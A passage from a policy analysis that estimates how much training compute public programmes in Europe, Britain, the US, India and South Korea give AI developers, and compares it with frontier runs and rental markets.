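The estimate could be off by a factor of two or three. The EU pays about half the cost of the big machines and controls a similar share of their time, and the host countries control the rest. If "overall capacity" means the EU's share, the grant is half as large, and at 30% utilisation it falls to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If EuroHPC counts the 2.5% in GPU-hours and EUROPA uses them all on JUPITER, where each hour provides the most compute, the grant could reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilisation. New machines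 could raise it further. Alice Recoque, a second machine of JUPITER's class, was on order but not yet running when the competition opened.

Pilz and colleagues provide a rough check. They put the total capacity of all AI supercomputers in the EU, public and private, at 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in March 2025. Using 2.5% of that for a year would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range, though their figure covers a different set of machines.

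The central estimate of the compute in EUROPA's grant is twice the training compute of Kimi K2.5 and a little more than that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both open-weight models. It is less than a fifth of the speculative figure for GPT-5 and about a fortieth of the one for Grok 4, both closed models from 2025. The training compute of the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. The grant therefore satisfies the second premise if the aim is an open-weight model like the best of early 2026, but it falls well short of what the leading closed developers use.

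EUROPA's model should have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027, according to a Taiwanese digest of foreign news (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*). The number of active parameters will matter more than the total. If the model had 30 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under half of the central estimate, leaving the rest for experiments and post-training. At the low end of the range, the grant would not cover even the main run. If all 500 billion parameters were active, the central estimate would be enough for only 4 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so the organisers had good reason to ask for a mixture of experts.

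Domyn's work so far has been much smaller. According to 葉, it released a 4-billion-parameter model called Domyn Edge in October 2026, after using Leonardo to train it on 13 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fortieth of the grant.

The value of the grant depends on how many chips are available at the same time, as well as on the total hours. Spread evenly over the year, the grant is equivalent to fewer than 1,000 of JUPITER's 24,000 chips. A training run at that pace would last most of the year, and its methods would be a year old when it finished. With a quarter of JUPITER, the consortium could use the same hours in two months. EuroHPC's published terms allow the consortium to use one or more machines but do not guarantee a large block of chips at the same time. A queue that gives EUROPA a few hundred chips at a time would seriously reduce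 the value of the award.

### Domyn's private cluster

Domyn is also building a supercomputer of its own, Colosseum, in southern Italy. The Next Web's *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* describes it as 80 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems with a rating of 115 exaflops, and NVIDIA puts the number of chips at 5,760. (An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.)

Colosseum's rating is far higher than the 1 exaflop that EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists for JUPITER, but the two ratings use different arithmetic. JUPITER's is for the 64-bit numbers that physics simulations need. Colosseum's matches Nvidia's specification for 4-bit numbers, including a zero-skipping shortcut that developers rarely use in training. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, JUPITER reaches about 24 exaflops and Colosseum about 14. Officials and journalists often compare exaflop ratings without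 correcting for this difference.

Even after the correction, Colosseum would match EUROPA's entire public grant in about 24 days at 40% utilisation. If Domyn used it for the model, public compute would account for only a small part of the result, and it would be hard to say what the grant had achieved. The Commission did not mention Colosseum when it announced the award. Domyn (2026) said in its announcement that it was building a large supercomputer with Nvidia and the UAE, but did not say that it would train EUROPA's model there. Domyn also has other uses for the machine, since it raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, and will need paying customers to cover the repayments. It might still set aside a few weeks for such a prestigious project.

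### OpenEuroLLM and smaller European grants

EUROPA's award is not clearly the largest in Europe. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium, led by Jan Hajič, that is developing fully open models for all the official EU languages. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. The project did not publish how many hours it had on each machine, and that makes a large difference to what they are worth. At 40% utilisation, 10 million hours would provide:

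- 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Leonardo's A100s
- 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on LUMI's MI250Xs
- 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the GH200s and H100s in JUPITER and MareNostrum 5

The total is somewhere between the first and last figures, so it could be as large as EUROPA's grant. Even at the low end, it is about three-quarters of Kimi K2.5's training compute. But OpenEuroLLM cannot easily use it all to train one model. Its hours are split across four machines in four countries, with three types of chip between them. Code tuned for Nvidia chips needs extra work to run well on LUMI's AMD chips. The project also planned to use some of the time on smaller models, to test designs before training its main ones.

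Most European users get far less. EuroHPC's AI Factories support companies and researchers around its supercomputers. Access is free for start-ups and small firms working on innovation and for researchers with suitable public funding, while larger companies may have to pay. Projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours apply through a separate track, according to Granted AI, a grant-listing site. On an H100, 50,000 hours provide 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, and EUROPA's central estimate is more than 160 times as much. Because the programme treats 50,000 hours as a large request, it suits projects that adapt existing models or train small ones, but nobody could train a frontier model through it without a special arrangement like the Grand Challenge.

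### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Research Resource has less capacity and is in very high demand. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, which would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they ran without a break. Start-ups alone have submitted more than 200 applications for a total of 67 million GPU-hours. Meeting those requests would occupy the whole machine for well over a year, leaving nothing for universities.

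The average request was for at most 335,000 hours, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Kimi K2.5's training compute, yet the programme could not have met every request. If the government gave the whole of Isambard-AI to one team for 90 days, the team would have about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than EUROPA's estimated grant, but the government would have to turn away nearly everyone else for a quarter of the year. The government has promised to expand the Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. A large award would then displace far fewer other projects, though training a frontier model will also take much more compute by that time.

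In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource was designed to support many projects. Researchers and teachers at American institutions can submit proposals for time on government machines or credits from companies. If all of the pilot's $110 million in federal and private contributions went on chips, it would buy about 44 million H100-hours at an assumed price of $2.50 each. That is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the speculative figure for GPT-5. But the pilot splits its resources among several hundred projects. With 500 equal shares, each project would receive 88,000 hours, enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the real shares are unequal and much of the support is not raw chip time.

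The Energy Department's machines can support much larger projects. Its main competition for time on Frontier and other leading machines, INCITE, awards up to 60% of the available hours to large computational studies, mostly in science. A million node-hours on Frontier is a large award. Each node has four MI250X chips, so such an award would provide about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, well under half of what Kimi K2.5 used. That would be enough to train a good mid-sized model, but the proposal would have to compete with others in fields such as fusion and materials science.

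### Which machines could host a frontier run

The table shows how much compute each machine could provide if one project had all of it for 90 days at 40% utilisation. For Solstice and the gigafactories, it assumes Blackwell chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Machine | Chips | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Other claims on its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | 44,500 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | nuclear weapons research |
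| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | climate, materials and medical simulation, other AI projects |
| Frontier, US | 37,600 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | competitively chosen science |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | university research, start-ups |
| Solstice, US (announced 2025) | 100,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | government science, industrial partners |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | about 100,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | commercial customers, other public users |

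El Capitan and JUPITER could each repeat GPT-5's estimated training run within the 90 days, and Frontier would need about six weeks more. None of the four existing machines could repeat Grok 4's training run in that time. Any of the four would be enough for an open-weight model on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. El Capitan is an unlikely candidate, though, because the government built it to simulate nuclear weapons and uses it for classified work.

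The table probably overstates what the older machines can do. Training runs on tens of thousands of chips suffer frequent hardware failures, and utilisation could fall well below 40% on a machine whose staff are more used to running simulations. Developers also have less experience of very large training runs on the 2021 AMD chips in LUMI and Frontier.

Solstice would increase the compute that US public programmes could give one project. The Energy Department announced it in October 2025 with Nvidia and Oracle, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice could supply Grok 4's estimated compute in about two months. Equinox, a smaller machine announced at the same time, would have 10,000 Blackwell chips and roughly match JUPITER's performance in 16-bit arithmetic. Under the department's new partnerships, companies help pay for machines and expect some of the computing time in return.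 The department would therefore have to bargain with these companies, as well as with its own scientists, before it could give most of Solstice to a single open model.

The EU's gigafactories would be of similar size. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for up to seven of them. Headline figures vary because they cover different things. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion in funding. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the whole programme at €30 billion, but says only about €1 billion was committed when it opened. The Next Web has since reported delays that alienated some of the partners.

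Private consortia will build the gigafactories and will want to sell most of their capacity. If public bodies received time in proportion to their funding, €10 billion out of €30 billion, they would have about 33,000 chips at each site. The public chips at one site could supply 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about four times the estimate for GPT-5. That would be enough for a larger run than any open-weight developer is known to have made by mid-2026. It is much less certain that it would still be enough when the sites open, and governments may prefer to divide their share among many firms, as they do now.

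A newer European plan would concentrate public compute in one laboratory. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission to combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years.

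The laboratory would have 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026). This is weak evidence, because AI agents wrote the article from another outlet's report and no person read it before publication. If the figure is right, it equals about a fifth of all the GPU-hours on EuroHPC's four big machines. On chips like JUPITER's, those hours would provide 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, about twelve times EUROPA's grant and twice the estimate for GPT-5. On A100s, they would provide less than a third of that.

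EFAI would then be the first public project in Europe with enough compute for a model on GPT-5's scale, but it may choose not to build one. Its purpose is to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so it might reasonably use its compute for thousands of small experiments with new designs. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

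## What publicly supported training has produced

Public compute has produced useful open-weight models, but no language model at the frontier. So the third premise, that recipients turn their compute into a capable model, holds only in part. BLOOM, which a volunteer project trained in France in 2022, was the largest language model anyone could freely download at the time. Most later models from public programmes have been well behind the best commercial open-weight models, with South Korea's Motif 3 as the main exception. A shortage of compute explains some of this gap, but several teams had far more compute than their main training run used.

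The table covers six language models. Training compute is calculated from each model's parameters and training tokens using the usual formula, so the figures exclude experiments and most post-training. The last column compares each model with the largest training run known when the model was released. For BLOOM, that was Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the other five, it was Grok 4, with a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

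| Project | Public resource | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Date | Licence | Share of largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, France | Jean Zay supercomputer | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | July 2022 | RAIL | 15% |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | Alps supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 1.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B, US | federal grant (see below) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | November 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 0.2% |
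| Sarvam 105B, India | subsidised rental | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 0.15% |
| Motif 3, South Korea | state-funded B200 chips | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ | August 2026 | MIT | 0.2% |
| Prelude 9B, EU | Leonardo supercomputer | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | by early December 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 0.1% |

The Apache and MIT licences allow almost any use, while BLOOM's RAIL licence prohibits a list of harmful uses. Apertus used 16 times as much compute as BLOOM, but the compute used in the largest known training run grew 200-fold between the two releases. The shares rely on an estimate of Grok 4's compute and would be seven to eight times as high if measured against GPT-5 instead.

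Olmo 3 only partly belongs in the table. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded its developer, Ai2, $152 million for OMAI, a project to build open models for science. Nvidia's share was $77 million. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips came online in May 2026, about six months after Olmo 3 was released. The first language model that Ai2 credits to OMAI is Olmo Hybrid, an experimental design that in some cases matched earlier models with about half as much training data.

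### Teams with compute to spare

Apertus is the strongest evidence against the view that compute is the main obstacle. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on up to 4,096 GH200 chips, using slightly more compute than was used to train Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model released less than five months later. In its developers' tests, Apertus came close to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language tasks but was weaker at mathematics and code. Meta had released that model 14 months earlier, after a training run of similar size.

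Some of the difference comes from design. Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas Kimi K2.5, a mixture of experts, uses about 32 billion. With nearly the same compute, Moonshot could therefore train on about 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as the Swiss team. The Swiss team trained on more than a thousand languages and removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including those that opted out after the text was collected. Unlike Kimi K2.5, Apertus is not a reasoning model.

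Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies supply the chips and the Indian government pays up to 40% of the rent for approved users, who pay less than a dollar an hour per chip on average. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received the largest award, 4,096 H100 chips, initially for six months. Over those six months, at 40% utilisation, the chips would supply about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice EUROPA's estimated grant. The main training run for Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model used about 3% of that, equivalent to five days on all the chips.

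Sarvam also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, ran experiments and did post-training, and its utilisation may have been far below 40%. Even so, a team limited only by its supply of chips would probably have trained the larger model for longer. Sarvam wanted a model that was good at Indian languages and cheap to run, which is a reason to use few active parameters.

### OpenCLIP

OpenCLIP is the clearest success for public compute, though it is not a typical language model. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, learned to match images with captions, and it can sort pictures into categories without being trained on examples of each. OpenAI published the method and the weights but kept private the 400 million image-caption pairs it trained on. LAION, a German non-profit, collected billions of pairs from the web and helped train new versions of CLIP on them.

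LAION trained one OpenCLIP model on JUWELS Booster, a public supercomputer in Jülich. The model correctly classified 75.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, while OpenAI's model of the same size scored 75.5%. A larger OpenCLIP model reached 78.0%, but LAION trained it on chips provided by the company Stability AI.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenCLIP and similar community projects match or beat comparable models from closed labs. Jenia Jitsev, one of its authors, works at both LAION and the Jülich centre. The ImageNet scores support the comparison with OpenAI, but Google's closed models BASIC and CoCa had already reached about 86%.

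LAION could catch OpenAI mainly because CLIP took little compute to train. Based on the operations per image, the Jülich model took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of BLOOM's total. At 40% utilisation, that takes under 40,000 GPU-hours on the machine's A100 chips, below the 50,000 at which EuroHPC's AI Factories treat a request as large. LAION's model processed 32 billion image-caption samples, 2.5 times as many as OpenAI's, so in this field the public project could use more compute than the company.

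LAION also had a published method to follow. It used OpenAI's released CLIP, the model it was reproducing, to discard pairs in which the caption did not fit the picture. Without CLIP, sorting billions of noisy web captions would have been much harder.

Tan and colleagues found that individual OpenCLIP models had one to two million monthly downloads in January 2026, compared with 170,000 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Repeating the approach with a frontier language model would be difficult because the largest ones take thousands of times as much compute and their developers no longer publish how they train them.

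### South Korea's competition

South Korea gave chips to several teams and eliminated some after each evaluation. The government started the project in June 2025 and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). Five teams took part in the first round. In January 2026, the science ministry dropped the two led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used components from Alibaba's Qwen, although the rules required teams to build their models from scratch. The ministry then held an extra selection to fill a vacant place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up.

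*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that each team had about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and that the three remaining teams were to get about 1,000 each in the second half. The ministry valued the second-half support at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. A thousand of these chips could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation. One Korean team can therefore get more compute in six months than EUROPA's estimated grant provides in a year.

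The ministry published partial results of the second round in August. The table's figures come from *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026).

| Assessment | Maximum points | Average of four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Government benchmark tests | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
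| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, whose model, Motif 3, had the highest score on the international index. It scored 47 out of 100, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31), as Lee reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). Upstage advanced without coming first in any of the five assessments.

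This could happen because the index counted for 25 points in the scoring formula, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG added only about 4 points to its total. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user evaluation and 2.4 apart in the expert one, enough to cancel Motif's advantage. Ryu Je-myung, the vice science minister, said that Motif had done less well on usability. Motif objected and asked whether the testers had known which company made each model. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance.

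Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the index. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked and found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

Motif 3 is also competitive with much more expensive models. The model card, Motif Technologies' *Motif 3*, sets its scores beside those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used about ten times as much training compute:

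| Benchmark | What it tests | Motif 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | tasks on a computer's command line | 74.9 | 64.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| OmniScience, accuracy | factual knowledge | 30.1 | 42.9 |

Motif was competitive in coding but had far less factual knowledge, roughly as one would expect from a smaller training run followed by good post-training. The technical report *Motif 3* (Lim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes training six specialist versions by reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, on worked examples, then distilling all seven into one model. The design builds on methods that DeepSeek and Alibaba had published.

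The other teams had been in the competition longer, which suggests that skill mattered more than access to chips. Model size did not determine the outcome either. SK Telecom's entry has 688 billion parameters in total, more than twice as many as Motif 3, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026). LG had also made its model much larger, but the model improved modestly after the first round. Lim Woo-hyung, LG's research co-head, called this modest improvement part of a necessary technical test.

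Anyone can download Motif 3 under the MIT licence, but terms vary among the teams. SK Telecom released its first-round model under Apache 2.0, while LG used its own, more restrictive licence.

The government now doubts that a competition is the right way to build a frontier model. It plans to start a separate project in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Ryu said the ministry had to choose between giving rival companies more chips and pooling everything (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). The companies in the competition told him that reaching the frontier would require pooling. The competition continues, with more emphasis on industry-specific models, and should name two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign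 model project*, 2026).

### Prelude 9B

Prelude 9B is the first official model from OpenEuroLLM, the consortium of 20 European institutions which has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public machines. The team trained it on 1,024 of Leonardo's roughly 13,800 A100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 50 days and 1.2 million GPU-hours. That is 4% to 12% of the consortium's compute, depending on how its hours are divided among the machines.

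OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, gives the benchmark results in words. On multilingual tests, Prelude ranked "consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated". On English tests, after the team removed questions that also appeared in the training data, it was broadly competitive with other fully open models of similar size. The English claim does not cover commercial open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama.

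Those models had more training. Prelude's architecture closely follows that of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but Alibaba trained its model on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times Prelude's total. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 50% more than OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude. If the relation between compute and capability in the Llama family applied here, Qwen3-8B would be about 3 points ahead of Prelude on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alibaba also distilled larger models into Qwen3-8B, which should widen the gap.

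Prelude is also unfinished by commercial standards. It is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but has not been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse requests. OpenEuroLLM planned to release a post-trained version within weeks. It has also described a separate training run for a 32-billion-parameter model, which will be a better test of what the consortium can do with its grant.

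### Fragmentation and experiments

Tan and colleagues blame Europe's results partly on how public bodies divide their compute. Research groups used European and national grants to train separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian. These models work in their languages, but Tan and colleagues think that dividing public resources among them left no project with enough for a frontier model. Broader multilingual projects were meant to solve this.

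Europe has several of those too. EuroLLM trained a 22-billion-parameter model on more than 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages, including all the EU's official ones. That took at least 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly the same as Prelude. EuroLLM also has a separate grant of 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*. A third project, for Italian and other European languages, received 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo, according to EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty*. With four chips per node, that is about another 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

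Combining these three sums would triple the compute for one model. At the Llama rate, this would add about 3 points on the capabilities index, which the frontier gains in less than three months. Splitting grants therefore cannot explain most of the gap between these models and the leading ones. The split probably does more harm by dividing engineers and experiments, since each team has to collect data, build training software and find out for itself what goes wrong.

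Ai2 estimates that in some cases exploratory work uses 82% of the compute in a training effort, leaving 18% for the final run. The whole effort then needs between five and six times as much compute as the final run. For a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5, the total would be about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 22 million H100 GPU-hours.

Some of this compute goes to comparing designs, as Motif's technical report shows. Lim and colleagues tested designs on models of about 10 billion parameters before using the best ones in Motif 3. One new component reached the same training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with 9.2% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's version. Such small savings add up, but finding each one takes several training runs.

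The 82% figure is an internal estimate from Ai2 and covers only some projects. A team that can reuse other people's results should need less exploration. OpenEuroLLM borrowed Qwen's architecture and took much of its data from earlier open projects, including Ai2's. Ai2 gives this as a reason to publish everything, since a closed company's failed experiments help nobody else.

The estimate also makes some of the low shares less surprising, since a team that spends less than a fifth of its compute on the main run may be working normally. But the estimate cannot fully explain Sarvam's 3%, or Motif's use of less than a tenth of what 768 chips could supply in half a year. Late chip deliveries, low utilisation and tight deadlines are plausible reasons for the rest of the shortfall.

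### Data, staff and queues

Most European languages have too little text for training. About 80% of Prelude's data is English, mathematics or code. The other 2 trillion tokens are spread over more than 30 languages, an average of about 60 billion each, and the smaller languages get far less. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM responded by creating a large multilingual synthetic dataset, as OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported in March. Money can also help, and South Korea has set aside 800 billion won, about 17% of its new frontier budget, for training data.

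Publicly funded teams also often work under stricter data rules. Apertus's developers gave up text that many companies would have used. Teams that publish their data also risk having outsiders find problems in it. In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION's largest dataset, and LAION withdrew the dataset until it had removed the links. Outsiders cannot check closed developers' private datasets in the same way.

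A large number of contributors does not guarantee a strong model. BLOOM had more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), whereas Motif 3's technical report has 27 authors. Yet BLOOM ranked below OpenAI's original GPT-3, which was two years older, in Stanford's HELM comparison.

BLOOM's team was also unlucky that DeepMind published its Chinchilla study in March 2022, later in the same month that BLOOM's main training run began. The study found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. It recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but BLOOM was trained on about two. By that rule, the team could have used the same compute to train a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. DeepMind's own Chinchilla model used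 only 1.5 times as much compute as BLOOM and clearly beat GPT-3. A company with experienced researchers may find such a result before it plans a large run, but a public project usually has to wait for somebody to publish it.

Sharing a machine also adds delays. Many public supercomputers stop each job after 24 hours to give other users a turn, and the next job has to queue. A 50-day run would need at least 50 jobs, and if each waited six hours to start, the run would take about 12 days longer without using any more of the team's allocation. A computing centre can avoid these delays by reserving chips. Jean Zay's operators reserved 384 A100s for BLOOM for several months, plus a few spares because one or two chips failed in a typical week. Reserving a much larger block would be harder because it would keep other researchers off the machine.

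### Goals other than the frontier

Many of these teams had goals other than building the most capable general model. BLOOM's contributors wanted a model that covered 46 languages, and Sweden's GPT-SW3 project aimed to build one for the Nordic languages. A modest score on an English coding test does not mean they failed at those goals. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, makes a similar argument for his country's original project, saying that industry does not always need a huge model and that cost, speed and security matter too.

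A language model for Finnish or Hindi still competes with commercial models, which have improved at many languages without their developers making a special effort for each one. A funder would therefore need to compare its model with the best commercial ones in that language, using tests written by native speakers. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that companies and public bodies in Korea will keep using the national models if the new project produces a stronger one.

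Defenders of fully open models also reply that benchmark scores do not measure the models' value to research. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, says that researchers with the training data can trace a model's answer back to similar passages it learned from. This is impossible with an ordinary open-weight model. Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study how the frequency of names in the training data affects which facts a model recognises, and said the work was possible only with a fully open model.

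Prelude offers similar opportunities because its team saved a copy of the model about every 20 billion tokens, or roughly 500 copies over the run. Researchers can use the published copies to find out things they couldn't learn from a benchmark score, such as when the model learned a particular grammatical rule and which text it had just read.

This is a good reason to fund fully open models, but the case for funding frontier models is different. A 9-billion-parameter model is enough for many studies of how training works, and training one costs a small fraction of a frontier run. It is less useful for studying abilities that appear mainly in stronger systems, such as working for hours on a large piece of software. Researchers studying those abilities need a fully open model that is also highly capable, and no public programme has produced one so far.

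## Training capacity available outside government programmes

A research group without a public grant can rent chips, ask a company to donate time on its machines, or pool computers with strangers over the internet. If any of these gave small developers as much compute as a programme like EuroHPC, public compute would add little, and the argument's fifth premise would fail. Renting comes closest, but the length of the contract is the main obstacle, more than the hourly price.

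### What a large run costs to rent

The price of renting an H100 depends on the seller and the terms. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies specialising in GPUs) stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged about $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which was updated that month. For the newer B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 in late November.

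At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9 million hours on H100s or 2.8 million on B200s. The chips alone would cost:

| Chip and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $19 million |
| H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $25 million |
| H100, Amazon prepaid | $5.97 | $41 million |
| B200, implied | $9.52 | $26 million |

The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but costs 3.5 times as much as the cheapest H100 in the table, so the H100 is the better buy for this job.

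These sums are small by industry standards. At the transaction price, EUROPA's estimated grant would cost about $23 million to rent, or 2% of what Domyn raised for its own supercomputer and other plans. The final run is only part of the cost, though. If experiments took 82% of the compute, as Ai2 found in some of its projects, the whole project would cost about $106 million.

### Why short rentals are hard to get

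To finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days, a developer needs about 3,200 H100s. Few providers will rent out that many for three months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most rentals run for at least six months, and that large providers want at least a year and prefer two or three. At $2.74 an hour, 3,200 chips for a year cost $77 million, four times the price of the run. The developer could use the other nine months for experiments or sublet the chips, as some renters do, but it would have to commit the money first.

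Providers would much rather sign long contracts with big AI companies than rent 3,200 chips to a university for one summer. They borrow to buy chips, and a five-year contract with a reliable customer lets them borrow on good terms for the same five years, without the risk that rents fall before they repay the loan. One huge deal also takes less sales work than dozens of small ones. The big AI companies sign contracts for tens of thousands of chips and renew them on their older clusters, which keeps those chips off the market.

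The shortage made this worse in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which also helps to arrange rentals, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then on-demand chips had sold out, and half the providers it asked could not offer even 64 H100s or H200s together. Some small AI companies were signing contracts for more than four years and paying over 20% in advance. This could reverse if there is a glut, because providers would again compete on price to keep their machines busy, as they did before late 2025.

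### The US plan for a market in compute

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 identified the same problem. According to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, most academics and many start-ups cannot afford long contracts. The plan proposed to "accelerate the maturation of a healthy financial market for compute", modelled on commodity spot markets, where people buy for immediate delivery, and forward markets, where they agree a price today for later delivery. It assigned the work to the standards institute NIST, the White House science office and the National AI Research Resource pilot, in collaboration with industry.

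Exchanges have since tried to build part of this market. In August 2026 the exchange operator CME announced futures on H100 and B200 rental prices, to launch on 5 October. A developer planning to rent a million GPU-hours in six months could buy futures at, say, $2.80 per GPU-hour. If the price then rose to $3.50, the futures would pay $700,000, enough to cover the increase.

The launch was delayed after the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, extended its review to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). Most rental prices come from private contracts, so the regulator wanted to know whether the index behind the futures was representative and whether a large supplier or customer could manipulate it. On 18 November, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for compute futures (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure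 for compute futures*, 2026).

Futures of this kind would protect a small developer from a price rise but would not give it access to chips. They might be more useful indirectly, by letting a provider or its bank insure against falling rents. A provider with that protection would have less need of a five-year customer and could offer shorter contracts. The comparison with commodities is limited, because nobody can store compute. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that an hour on an idle chip is lost. Oil traders can fill tanks when prices are low and sell during a shortage, but a GPU market has no such reserve.

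### Donated compute

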